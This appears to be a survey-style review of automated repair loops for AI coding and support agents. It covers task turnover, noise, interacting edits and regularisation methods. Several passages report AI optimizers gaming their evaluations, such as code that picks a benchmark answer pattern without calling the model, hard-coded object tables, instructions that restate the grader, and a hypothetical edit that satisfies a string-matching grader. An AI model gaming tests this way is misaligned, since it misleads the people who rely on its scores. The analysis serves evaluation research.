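*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of gained and lost tasks. It tests four repair methods, GEPA, AHE, HyperAgents and A-Evolve, with GPT-5.4 as the fixed model. HyperAgents can also rewrite parts of its own repair procedure. A-Evolve always edits the agent with the best validation score and accepts only edits that raise that score.

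Each method started from two coding agents, MiniSWE and Codex. The loop could edit all of MiniSWE, including its source code, but only the prompts, skills, settings and outer control code of Codex. The benchmarks were τ³-Banking, which has 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank, and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 tasks. There were sixteen searches in total, each with 20 rounds.

Each benchmark had 50 training tasks, 19 or 20 validation tasks, and 20 or 27 test tasks. AHE and HyperAgents scored their candidates on the training tasks, and GEPA and A-Evolve on the validation tasks. After each search, Wang and colleagues ran the seed agent and the final agent eight times on every task, so the scores below include tasks the loop had used. Reliability is the mean success rate over the eight runs, and coverage is the share of tasks solved at least once. A gained task is one the seed agent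 never solved and the final agent solved at least once, and a lost task is the reverse.

| Benchmark and agent | Method | Reliability (%) | Coverage (%) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Cost per attempt ($) | Cost of the search ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | Seed | 27.4 | 54.6 | | | 0.78 | |
| | AHE | 32.9 | 66.0 | 15 | 4 | 0.89 | 1,235 |
| | HyperAgents | 32.6 | 57.7 | 13 | 10 | 0.82 | 867 |
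| | A-Evolve | 26.3 | 55.7 | 7 | 6 | 0.69 | 1,058 |
| | GEPA | 28.2 | 58.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.99 | 2,263 |
| Banking, Codex | Seed | 30.3 | 56.7 | | | 0.98 | |
| | AHE | 36.2 | 62.9 | 12 | 6 | 1.11 | 1,385 |
| | HyperAgents | 36.9 | 66.0 | 11 | 2 | 1.10 | 1,176 |
| | A-Evolve | 28.1 | 57.7 | 9 | 8 | 0.95 | 1,524 |
| | GEPA | 29.5 | 53.6 | 6 | 9 | 0.98 | 2,373 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | Seed | 65.9 | 86.5 | | | 0.77 | |
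| | AHE | 70.2 | 87.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.64 | 853 |
| | HyperAgents | 67.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 723 |
| | A-Evolve | 68.0 | 86.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 984 |
| | GEPA | 68.5 | 88.8 | 4 | 2 | 0.70 | 1,629 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | Seed | 69.9 | 89.9 | | | 0.89 | |
| | AHE | 72.1 | 91.0 | 5 | 4 | 0.97 | 1,066 |
| | HyperAgents | 72.6 | 86.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.11 | 987 |
| | A-Evolve | 68.0 | 87.6 | 1 | 3 | 1.03 | 1,254 |
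| | GEPA | 68.1 | 86.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.01 | 1,939 |

Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen cases and coverage in ten, but every repaired agent gained some tasks and lost others. For example, with HyperAgents and MiniSWE on Banking, reliability rose by 5.2 points even though the agent no longer solved ten tasks that the seed had covered.

Many of the changes in reliability are small. Only five of the eleven gains exceed twice their standard error, estimated from the spread between the eight passes. Four are the Banking gains of AHE and HyperAgents, and the fifth is AHE's gain with MiniSWE on Terminal-Bench 2.

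Wang and colleagues report deployment cost for eight attempts at one task, which the table converts to cost per attempt. The search cost is the total for all 20 rounds. Eight of the eleven agents with higher reliability also cost more per attempt. A more expensive attempt can still be worth it. On Banking, AHE's version of MiniSWE covered more tasks in four attempts ($3.56) than the seed did in eight ($6.23). But AHE's version lowered the cost per successful attempt only from about $2.84 to $2.71, so recovering the search cost would take roughly 9,000 successes.

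### How much turnover chance would produce

Wang and colleagues conclude that repair redistributes success among tasks, but coverage is a noisy measure of what an agent can do. A task with a 10% chance of passing on each run has a 57% chance of passing at least once in eight runs. Even if nobody changes the agent, there is about a one in four chance that the task will pass at least once in the first eight runs and never in the next eight, and so be counted as lost.

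The study has no second set of seed runs for comparison, but its data allow an estimate. In its last four passes, the unchanged MiniSWE seed solved eight Banking tasks that it had never solved in the first four. To extend this to eight runs against eight, suppose that the tasks' pass probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, chosen to match the seed's reliability and coverage. An unchanged seed would then gain and lose equal numbers of tasks on average:

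| Benchmark and agent | Expected from chance, each way | Average gained after repair | Average lost after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 7 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Banking, Codex | 7 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 3 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

The losses are about what chance would produce. Even the ten tasks lost by the HyperAgents version of MiniSWE are not far above the seven expected by chance. The repairs may still have broken some tasks, but we can't tell from these counts. The gains on Banking are larger than chance explains, mostly because of AHE and HyperAgents.

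Turnover between single runs can be larger still. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three runs of one unchanged harness passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, yet 20 tasks changed their outcome at least once. The totals stayed stable because the changes cancelled out. Expected turnover depends on the number of borderline tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. Of these, 83 never passed and 10 always did, so only the other 35 could show any turnover.

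When a repair clearly works, more tasks improve than get worse. *Learning from Research* (2026) compared three runs of a Qwen agent on each of AppWorld's harder tasks before a repair with three runs after it. The number of successful runs rose on 164 tasks, fell on 48 and stayed the same on 205. The agent had already passed about 73% of the improved tasks once or twice before the repair, so most of the gain came from doing those tasks more reliably.

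Success counts per task are therefore better evidence than coverage. Wang and colleagues read the traces behind 22 of the largest changes. On a database recovery task, the Codex seed destroyed the original log while inspecting it and failed all eight runs. GEPA's version copied the log first and passed seven, which is very unlikely to be luck. On an image-rendering task, MiniSWE submitted a program that needed no other files after A-Evolve's changes, and its passes rose from two to six. GEPA's version of Codex switched to a program that relied on other files, and its passes fell from six to one. That fall could still be chance, because one that large would happen about 4% of the time on a single task, and Wang and colleagues picked the largest falls from 89 or 97 tasks.

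Seven of the 13 improvements came from handling files and ordering actions better, while four of the nine losses came from a wrong detail, such as an incorrect date or a letter "o" read as a zero.

### Test tasks and other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also divide each change in reliability among the training, validation and test tasks. These figures are contributions to the change over the whole benchmark, not success rates:

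contribution = (change in the split's success rate) × (tasks in the split ÷ all tasks)

For AHE with MiniSWE on Banking, the contributions are 3.4, 0.9 and 1.2 points. Dividing by each split's share of the tasks gives a rise of about 6.6 points on the training tasks and 4.3 on the test tasks. HyperAgents with MiniSWE rose about 7 points on the training tasks but did not gain on the test tasks. The two methods had nearly the same overall gain but differed in how much they improved on the test tasks, although run-to-run noise alone gives a change measured on 27 test tasks a standard error of about 3 points.

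The test contribution was positive for ten of the sixteen agents. AHE and HyperAgents account for seven of these. All four Codex agents repaired by GEPA or A-Evolve did slightly worse on the test tasks.

For a harder test, Wang and colleagues ran the Banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers retail, airline and telecom support. They ran the Terminal-Bench agents on DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks. Coverage fell for seven of eight agents on τ²-bench and rose for seven of eight on DeepSWE. The falls on τ²-bench mean little, because the seeds already covered more than 96% of the tasks and no agent lost more than one point.

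Reliability followed a different pattern, rising for all four MiniSWE agents by 0.8 to 2.7 points on τ²-bench and falling by 0.2 to 2.3 points on DeepSWE. AHE's version of Codex covered 85.0% of the DeepSWE tasks, up from 77.0%, while its reliability barely changed (45.1% to 45.0%). The added coverage would help only a team that can run the agent several times and check the results.

### Edits that interact

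A repaired agent contains many edits, and their effects don't simply add up. Wang and colleagues split the edits in each of eight repaired agents into two groups of related changes, such as a new tool interface and a new set of instructions, and added each group separately to the seed. They also tested a generic reminder to use the tools and verify the result. Fifteen of the sixteen groups led to higher reliability than the reminder did. This comparison is a little generous to the groups, because the reminder lowered Codex's reliability on both benchmarks. Compared with the seed, eleven groups were better, one was equal and four were worse.

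If S₀ is the seed's reliability, S_A and S_B are the scores with one group added, and S_AB is the score with both, the interaction is

I = (S_AB − S₀) − (S_A − S₀) − (S_B − S₀)

For HyperAgents with MiniSWE on Banking, the new interface alone raised reliability by 7.0 points and the new instructions alone raised it by 4.6. Together they raised it by only 5.2, so the interaction I is about −6.3, with a 95% interval from −11.7 to −1.2. HyperAgents with Codex gave a similar result. For the two AHE agents on Banking, the interaction was indistinguishable from zero.

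Wang and colleagues interpret the negative values as interference, but the values would also be negative if two edits fixed the same failures. Such redundancy is at least as likely an explanation, because the interface alone scored only 1.8 points above the complete agent, which is within the noise.

Changes that lower the score when added alone can also be part of a repair that raises it. On Terminal-Bench 2, adding only the new instructions or only the new setup code from HyperAgents left Codex slightly below the seed, while the complete repaired agent scored 2.7 points above the seed.

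Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their AHE experiment. The new memory, tools and middleware gained 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points when each was added separately to the seed, while the new system prompt lost 2.3. The complete harness gained 7.3 points, slightly less than the 8.8 that the four separate changes add up to. Lin and colleagues compare it with a sum of 11.1, which leaves out the prompt's loss. They suggest that the memory, middleware and prompt all lead the agent to check its work at the end, and that combining them wastes steps on long tasks.

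### Which edits carry the gain

Even an edit that raises the score and breaks nothing may not have made the agent better at its job. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a gain on the training tasks into three parts. They build one version of the seed that uses as much computation as the repaired harness, for example by sampling several answers and taking a vote. They also build a version of the repaired harness without any shortcuts that fit only the benchmark. An AI agent finds the shortcuts, and a person reviews its proposals. Then

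overfitting = S(repaired) − S(repaired without shortcuts)

extra computation = S(seed with more computation) − S(seed)

remainder = S(repaired without shortcuts) − S(seed with more computation)

The three parts add up to the total gain. The remainder includes gains from any shortcuts the audit misses, so it is an upper limit on real improvement.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and repair method. The repair methods were Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a written skill file. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half the gain in 14 cases.

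The clearest shortcut was in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. Of the 35 training questions, 21 had an option to the effect that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved, and this option was always the right answer. All three methods discovered this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that picked the option without calling the model. The same pattern occurs in the test questions, so the shortcut also raises test scores. With one small Qwen model, the repaired harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

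On ALFWorld, a simulated household, Meta-Harness replaced two small models with rules about where objects are usually found. On CREATE, which rewards a large and varied set of answers, much of the gain came from calling the model more often.

The results on SWE-bench Verified were more encouraging. One harness for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 13 more of the 48 tasks, raising the score by 27.1 points. Three of those gains disappeared when Ding and colleagues disabled a rule warning against large patches, which the proposer had fitted to the training tasks. The seed harness solved three more of the 13 when given another attempt. The remaining seven gains came from changes such as telling the agent when an edit had not modified any file, which should help on almost any codebase.

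A gain may not carry over to new tasks even when a large part of it remains after accounting for overfitting and extra computation. For two other models on SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found no overfitting and no effect of extra computation, but the repaired harness did worse than the seed on the test tasks. Outside ALFWorld, the test gain was smaller than the training gain in 13 of 15 cases and negative in four. Choosing the harness with the best validation score instead of the best training score helped in ten of 16 cases and hurt in six.

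The averages depend heavily on the benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath, where shortcuts were easy to find, supply 13 of the 21 cases.

### Protecting solved tasks

A gate can forbid or penalise losses directly. *SAGE* counts wins w and losses ℓ on the same validation tasks and accepts an edit only if w − λℓ is positive, where λ is at least 1. It also requires the wins to outweigh the losses in a coin-toss test weighted by λ, and caps the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. Compared with a gate based only on the average, SAGE's gate broke fewer solved tasks in 19 of 20 settings, and it had the highest final score in all 20.

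*Beneath the Surface* seems to suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues pooled the seed, the final agent and two other candidates from each of the sixteen searches, and passed them through two gates in a fixed order. The strict gate required a higher average than the current agent's and an average loss per task of at most 0.05, measured on 19 or 20 tasks with two runs each. They then used the test tasks, with eight runs each, to identify the best candidate. The strict gate kept the best candidate in six of the sixteen pools, while the original gates had kept it in fifteen.

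This comparison is weaker evidence about strict gates than it appears. Three of the four original gates accept every candidate that completes its evaluation, so they could hardly lose the best one. The fourth, from A-Evolve, kept the best candidate in three of its four pools, while the strict gate kept it in two. In three of the strict gate's six successes, the best candidate was the seed, which both gates always keep.

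The strict gate also had too little data. If two identical agents each run a task twice, and each run passes with probability p, the expected loss from one agent to the other is p(1 − p)(1 − p(1 − p)), which is 0.19 when p is one half. Averaged over the tasks with the beta distributions used above, the expected loss is 0.07 to 0.08, so the gate's limit of 0.05 would reject an unchanged agent more often than not. A replay also can't show what the loop would have proposed after a rejection.

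A strict gate can also miss losses. *HarnessX* (2026) rejects any edit that breaks a solved task, but counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. A task whose pass probability falls from 90% to 60% still passes this test 84% of the time. In one telecom support run, the loop added a reminder to the agent in each of five rounds. The sixth reminder conflicted with earlier ones, and the score dropped from 94.7% to 80.7%. On GAIA with GPT-5.4, the score fell from 73.8% at the start to 49.5% at the end.

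One remedy in *HarnessX* is to keep several versions of the harness. When an edit helps some tasks and hurts others, the loop creates a new version and sends each kind of task to the version that has done best on it. With this change, the GAIA run ended at 87.4%, but this is a training result because the loop used the same 103 tasks to write the edits, choose the versions and measure the score.

Hamm and Zhang show how small losses add up when the gate compares each edit only with the current version. If each edit may lower one category by 5 points, ten edits may lower it by 50. They instead compare every category with its score at the start or with its best score so far. When the gate used only the current version, at least one category had a serious loss at some point in 13 of 30 runs, while the average rose. This happened in none of the 30 with either of the other comparisons, though the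 gate accepted fewer edits.

Old successes can be mistaken too. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) recorded faulty outputs from 60 skills as if they were correct, then proposed the right fix for each skill. Protecting the recorded behaviour blocked 31% of the fixes. A rule for retiring outdated tests cut this to 8%, while the share of harmful edits accepted barely changed (11% to 12%). *GRASP* (2026) tries to save good edits by giving its proposer one chance to narrow the best candidate to fewer situations if it breaks a task.

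### Audit-Guided Evolution

Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise A-Evolve in four places and called the result Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE). When several agents tie for the best validation score, AGE edits the one that has lost the fewest tasks relative to the seed. Its diagnosis must separate what the trace shows from what the model infers. The proposer must state when an edit should apply and check that it doesn't conflict with existing instructions. The gate accepts a new agent if its validation score is higher, as before, or if it ties and is cheaper to run. AGE can therefore still accept an edit that breaks tasks the agent had already solved.

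| Benchmark and agent | Reliability (%) | Change from seed (points) | Coverage (%) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Cost of the search ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 34.0 | +6.6 | 66.0 | 13 | 2 | 1,071 |
| Banking, Codex | 38.1 | +7.9 | 67.0 | 15 | 5 | 1,481 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 71.8 | +5.9 | 89.9 | 5 | 2 | 983 |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 73.5 | +3.5 | 92.1 | 3 | 1 | 1,161 |

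AGE had the highest reliability in all four settings, and the highest or tied-highest coverage. Its reliability lead over A-Evolve is large, at 3.8 to 10 points, but its lead over the best of the other three methods is only 0.9 to 1.6 points, which is within the noise of one search per setting. The search costs also exclude the diagnostic work that led to the design.

Wang and colleagues designed AGE after studying results on these same two benchmarks, including the test tasks, and they report its scores only for each benchmark as a whole. They also didn't test the four revisions separately, so rejecting edits that tie, for example, might have worked just as well alone. Showing that the revisions help in general would require testing them on a benchmark that wasn't used to design them.

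## How edits become fitted to the sampled cases

A repair loop overfits when its edits raise the score on the tasks it used but don't help on new ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports such a case on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where evolved harnesses brought no average gain on 34 test tasks, and attributes it to task-specific shortcuts. A loop can also fail to bring a gain because it accepted edits that scored well by chance or used its validation tasks too often, but neither problem is visible in the edits themselves. A shortcut is, because the prompt or code contains something that fits only the sampled tasks, though some kinds of shortcut are much easier to find than others.

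### Copied answers, narrow rules and growing prompts

The crudest fitted edits copy an answer or task detail into the prompt. Proposers often read the correct answers next to the failed runs, so copying is easy. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, show how much exposure to the answers can inflate a score. Accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when their prompt optimizer received those examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not.

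*AgentGrad* (2026) traces copied answers through a prompt optimizer that gives its agents hints based on the correct answers. A language-model judge found answer content in 22.4% of the intermediate outputs written with these hints, in 11.5% of the comments on single tasks, and in none of 312 comments generalised beyond single tasks. Even so, 3 of the 48 final prompts contained details of particular tasks, possibly from worked examples that the optimizer also received, so an audit has to include the final prompt.

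A program can search a prompt for strings from the training tasks and their answers, but this search will miss paraphrases. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) adds a test that tries to reconstruct the reference answer from the prompt.

Code can also be fitted to a benchmark. Ding and colleagues show that the ALFWorld rules Meta-Harness wrote to replace a small Qwen model include a table of likely locations for 47 objects and fixed patterns for reading the task sentence. Counting model calls would expose this immediately, because the rules make none. Rewording the tasks would probably expose it too, since the patterns rely on particular phrases.

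A rule can also be correct and contain no answer, yet be too narrow to help on new tasks. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) gives an example from object counting. The rule "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" helps on very few questions, while an instruction to list every item before counting helps on nearly all of them. To detect narrow rules, a team can count how many new tasks each rule applies to, or rerun the tasks without it.

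Prompts grow as narrow rules accumulate. In an experiment by Fu and colleagues, TextGrad expanded a prompt from 41 to 351 tokens in 12 steps, while accuracy on harder versions of the task fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. Prompt growth is the easiest symptom of overfitting to monitor. If the prompt keeps getting longer and the score on a different set of tasks doesn't rise, the additions are probably patches for single cases.

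### Habits that suit one format or grader

Some edits fit the way a benchmark presents or grades its work without mentioning any task. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports two clear examples from running several repair methods on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that restates the benchmark's grading scheme, including that the grader reads only the submitted file. Test-Time Harness Evolution (TTHE) added ten blocks of instructions totalling about 8,500 words. Two of them apply only to documents with tracked changes, which are common in Harvey LAB and rare elsewhere.

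Neither a search for task names nor an ordinary test set would reveal a problem with either harness. On 40 legal tasks that the loop hadn't used, the Meta-Harness version improved from 86.9% to 89.2%, because those tasks have the same format and grader as the ones the loop had used. On three other benchmarks of office work, it gained only 0.9 points on average, and the TTHE version lost 1.7. *TransHarness* (2026) also finds that gains can turn into losses on a new benchmark. To detect these habits, someone has to test the harness on similar work in a different format or notice the grader's vocabulary in the instructions.

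An edit can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. If the refund agent's grader only searched the final message for "refund complete", an instruction to always write those words would pass every test. The clearest documented cases come from software repair. *Astor* (2018) describes a study in which most patches from three repair tools avoided a bug by deleting the functionality that contained it. Making the grader read-only doesn't prevent this, because the edit exploits what the grader doesn't check. A second, independently written grader has a better chance of catching it.

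### Patches that passed the available tests

Automated program repair tools search for a patch that makes a faulty program pass every test in a given set. Tests cover only part of what a program should do, so a patch can pass them all and still be wrong. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how often this happened.

Smith and colleagues collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from students in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote the first from the requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the second to exercise every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave the first suite to two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, and kept the second for evaluation.

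The instructor's tests exposed a fault in 778 of the programs. Over 62,240 attempts per tool, GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of these programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57.1%. Each patch passed every test the tool was given, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75.0% of the generated tests.

One program, meant to return the median of three numbers, passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. When GenProg repaired it using the generated tests, one patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Only one generated test, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, had a second number smaller than the first, and its median happened to be the third number. The patched program passed all six generated tests but returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It passed only five of the instructor's tests, one fewer than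 before.

When a program already passed most of its tests, TrpAutoRepair was more likely to break generated tests than to fix them, and GenProg brought little improvement. A workflow with a high success rate is in a similar position because it has few failures left to fix and many passing tasks that an edit could break.

Patches built with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches built with the generated tests did on the instructor's. This is a reason to write training tasks from a workflow's requirements instead of generating them from its existing behaviour. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools' patches did not differ significantly from them in this respect. Part of the problem is therefore incomplete evidence, whether a person or a tool writes the patch.

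The correct versions of these programs had 13 to 24 lines, and each suite had at most ten tests, so the 75% figure may not apply to larger software. But patches for programs not written by students overfit too. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted, and another in which the rate for three tools was 92% to 98%. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) found that patches from four tools typically broke more functionality than they repaired, and that larger test suites helped only slightly.

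Extra tests can identify many bad patches after they are generated. According to *Astor*, Opad filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches using fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs. A crash is easier to recognise in such a test than a wrong refund, so fuzzing a workflow would also require a way to judge its answers to the new inputs.

### Why a larger search space leaves more room for overfitting

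Counterexample-guided synthesis can overfit as well, at least temporarily. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, define the potential for overfitting. Let E be the grammar, meaning the set of programs that the tool may write, S the problem with its specification, and Z the examples collected so far. Then

Ω(S, Z) = the number of programs in E that fit every example in Z but violate the specification

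In the earlier problem, the tool must find a program that computes x + x. If it can only write c·x, with c equal to 0, 1 or 2, and its one example maps 1 to 2, then only c = 2 fits and Ω is 0. If it can also add a constant d from the same range, two wrong programs, x + 1 and the constant 2, fit the example too, so Ω rises to 2. A second example, which maps 2 to 4, rules out both.

Adding programs to a grammar can never lower Ω, because every wrong program that fitted the examples is still in the grammar. Padhi and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any number of examples m, if a grammar can express enough different functions, then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it can't solve with m examples. If the grammar can express every function on a finite set of inputs, some problem requires an example for every input.

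In a test of five synthesis tools on 180 problems with six grammars of increasing size, every tool failed on some problems with a larger grammar that it could solve with a smaller one. On one problem, a tool called LoopInvGen needed 19 rounds with simple comparisons and 88 with full integer arithmetic. Overfitting wasn't the main reason for slower searches, though. Among the cases where a larger grammar slowed LoopInvGen down, the number of rounds rose in only 27% and stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that in those cases the tool had more programs to search.

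Their remedy is to run the tool with several grammars at once and take the first correct solution. A repair loop could similarly try prompt edits before code edits. The comparison is imperfect because a synthesis tool's verifier rejects every overfitted program, so overfitting only slows the tool down, while a repair loop may deploy an overfitted edit. Ω also measures only how many wrong programs there are, not how likely the proposer is to write them. A language model that tends to write general rules might overfit less, even with free access to code, than one that lacks this tendency and can edit only prompts.

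### TextReg: limiting narrow rules in prompts

Fu and colleagues apply the idea of regularisation, which in machine learning means penalising complexity so that a model fits its training data less closely. They define the inefficiency of a prompt p as

I(p) = (number of tokens in p) × (1 − s̄(p))

where s̄(p) is the average scope of its rules, from 0 for rules that never apply to 1 for rules that always do. A prompt of 100 tokens with an average scope of 0.9 has an inefficiency of 10, and one of 350 tokens with a scope of 0.5 has 175. An ideal optimizer would minimise the training error plus a multiple of I(p).

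Nobody can measure scope directly, so TextReg never calculates I(p). It uses a language model to approximate the penalty in three stages:

1. Before each rewrite, the model labels every suggested correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. A list called RuleBank records how often each rule has come up, and recurring rules get more trust.
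2. After the rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the old one. If it has grown by more than 20%, or the model judges that its rules have become narrower, TextReg writes an instruction to compress or generalise it.
3. The next rewrite follows both the new corrections and this instruction, but the corrections take priority.

The main experiments used 36 training examples per run, with a validation set to decide which prompts to keep. For two kinds of puzzle, logical deduction and tracking swapped objects, the training examples involved three objects and the final tests involved five or seven. The table gives the average accuracy over these four tests and four small language models, calculated from the paper's results.

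| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompt to think step by step | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 53.2 |
| REVOLVE, which also tracks how responses change | 54.8 |
| TextGrad with a penalty on length | 55.5 |
| TextGrad with about as many model calls as TextReg | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 60.2 |

TextGrad's optimized prompts improved on three-object puzzles but did no better than the fixed prompt on harder ones. TextReg did seven points better, but its filtering and checking roughly double the number of calls to the model that writes the edits. When TextGrad used the same number of calls to choose among eight rewrites per step, it closed about two thirds of the gap. The remaining 2.3 points are better evidence for the effect of regularisation than the full seven-point gap.

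The benefit came with a small loss on new three-object puzzles, where TextReg scored about two points below TextGrad. The tests used small models answering one question at a time, so they don't show how TextReg would work on an agent's instructions.

Fu and colleagues define prompt overfitting as training error falling while the gap between training and target error widens. The gap can widen even when the new prompt is better on both sets. For example, if training error falls from 30% to 10% and target error from 40% to 35%, the gap grows from 10 to 25 points.

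### RRSI: limiting what a harness loop may keep

In September 2026, Xia and colleagues applied regularisation to whole harnesses. Their method, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI), lets the proposer edit any part of the harness but restricts how much it can change at once and which changes survive. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current harness on the training tasks and summarise its failures.
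2. Set a limit on the number of separate edits in each candidate. The limit starts at three or four and falls to one.
3. Have the proposer write two candidates. It reads a history of earlier edits with their purpose, code, and effects on score and cost. If the score has stalled for three rounds, one candidate must try a kind of component that the loop hasn't changed before.
4. Have a critic, which is another language model, read the changed code. It rejects task names, answers, other logic specific to the benchmark, and code that does nothing.
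5. Run the remaining candidates on all the training tasks, and reject any that score too far below the best result so far or cost too much for what they gain.
6. Keep the best remaining candidate, or the current harness if none remains.
7. List components that have brought no gain in the last four or five rounds, so that the proposer can delete them.

The edit limit in round t of T is

bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · (1 + cos(πt/T))/2

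rounded to a whole number. Early candidates can therefore make coordinated changes, while late ones change one thing and are easier to judge.

The cost rule applies to gains larger than the noise, which Xia and colleagues estimate by repeatedly running the unchanged harness. If ΔS is the gain in score and ΔC the relative increase in tokens, a candidate must satisfy

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS

For coding, the loop lets a candidate use 10% more tokens, plus 25% for each additional pass. It accepted a candidate that gained seven passes and used 130% more tokens, because the limit for seven passes was 185%. A coding candidate whose gain is within the noise must save tokens or introduce a new kind of component. The second option can admit useless components, which the loop then has to remove.

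The noise band for coding is three passes in 178 runs, which may be too narrow. If 13% of outcomes changed on a rerun, as in Liu and Han's experiment, the difference in passes between two evaluations of the same harness would have a standard deviation of almost five. The floor in step 5 also depends on the best score ever measured, so one lucky result can block later edits.

### What RRSI gained

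RRSI has no separate validation set, so the loop uses the same training tasks to guide edits and to choose which ones to keep. The other scores below did not influence the search. All of them come from runs with Claude Opus 4.8, and Xia and colleagues ran each search twice.

| Benchmark | Role | Seed (%) | First search (%) | Second search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Training | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
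| SWE-bench Verified | Other benchmark | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Harvey LAB, 120 tasks | Training | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Harvey LAB, 40 tasks | Test | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| JobBench | Other benchmark | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| GDPval | Other benchmark | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| APEX-Agents | Other benchmark | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| EngDesign | Training | 50.0 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| Frontier-Eng | Other benchmark | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

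In the first search, the gains on the five other benchmarks ranged from 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified to 4.7 on JobBench. The 95% confidence interval for each gain excludes zero, and every score also rose in the second search. Language models grade JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents, but simulators grade Frontier-Eng, so the gains can't all come from a writing style that language models score highly.

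The largest training gain came from a separate search with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the model's Terminal-Bench score by 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting harness improved on the seed score of 76.8% by only 2.2 points. Much of the training gain was therefore specific to terminal tasks, though the higher seed score on SWE-bench Verified also left less room for improvement.

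The legal and office benchmarks show what the restrictions contribute. The last column averages JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents.

| Harness | Harvey LAB, training (%) | Harvey LAB, test (%) | Three other benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
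| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |
| RRSI without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 |
| RRSI without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 |
| RRSI without either | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |

Removing both groups of restrictions raised the training score by 2.3 points and eliminated most of the gain on other benchmarks, as we would expect if the restrictions prevent overfitting. However, Xia and colleagues report only one result for each reduced version, so the differences between the two groups may be partly due to chance.

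RRSI accepted only four of the 32 candidate edits it tested in this search. All four affect a check just before the agent finishes. For example, the harness now reads the completed file and reports any value from the source documents that is missing from it. This check would help with many kinds of written work.

The final harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, 55% more than the seed, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. But using more tokens isn't enough to raise scores, since AHE's harness used 3.82 million and scored below the seed on the other benchmarks.

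### Whether telling the proposer not to memorise works

Many loops instruct the proposer not to copy its training tasks. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) describe ReAPO, a prompt-optimizing agent with a rule that discourages it from reusing training inputs, correct answers or reasoning word for word. ReAPO's prompts did well on test tasks, but the paper's main ablations don't isolate the rule's effect.

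One of those ablations removed the guidance on analysing errors and handling noise, and cut the number of failures the optimizer examined from 15 to 5. Test scores fell by 2.8 to 7.4 points on four of five benchmarks. Examining more failures, with instructions for analysing them, may therefore improve generalisation more than a ban on copying.

Filters have clearer effects than instructions, at least on copied text. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* reports that rejecting prompts with too much answer text reduced direct copying and the ability to reconstruct the answer. In *AgentGrad*, answer content disappeared after the step that generalized comments on single tasks. Neither result shows how much test accuracy improved.

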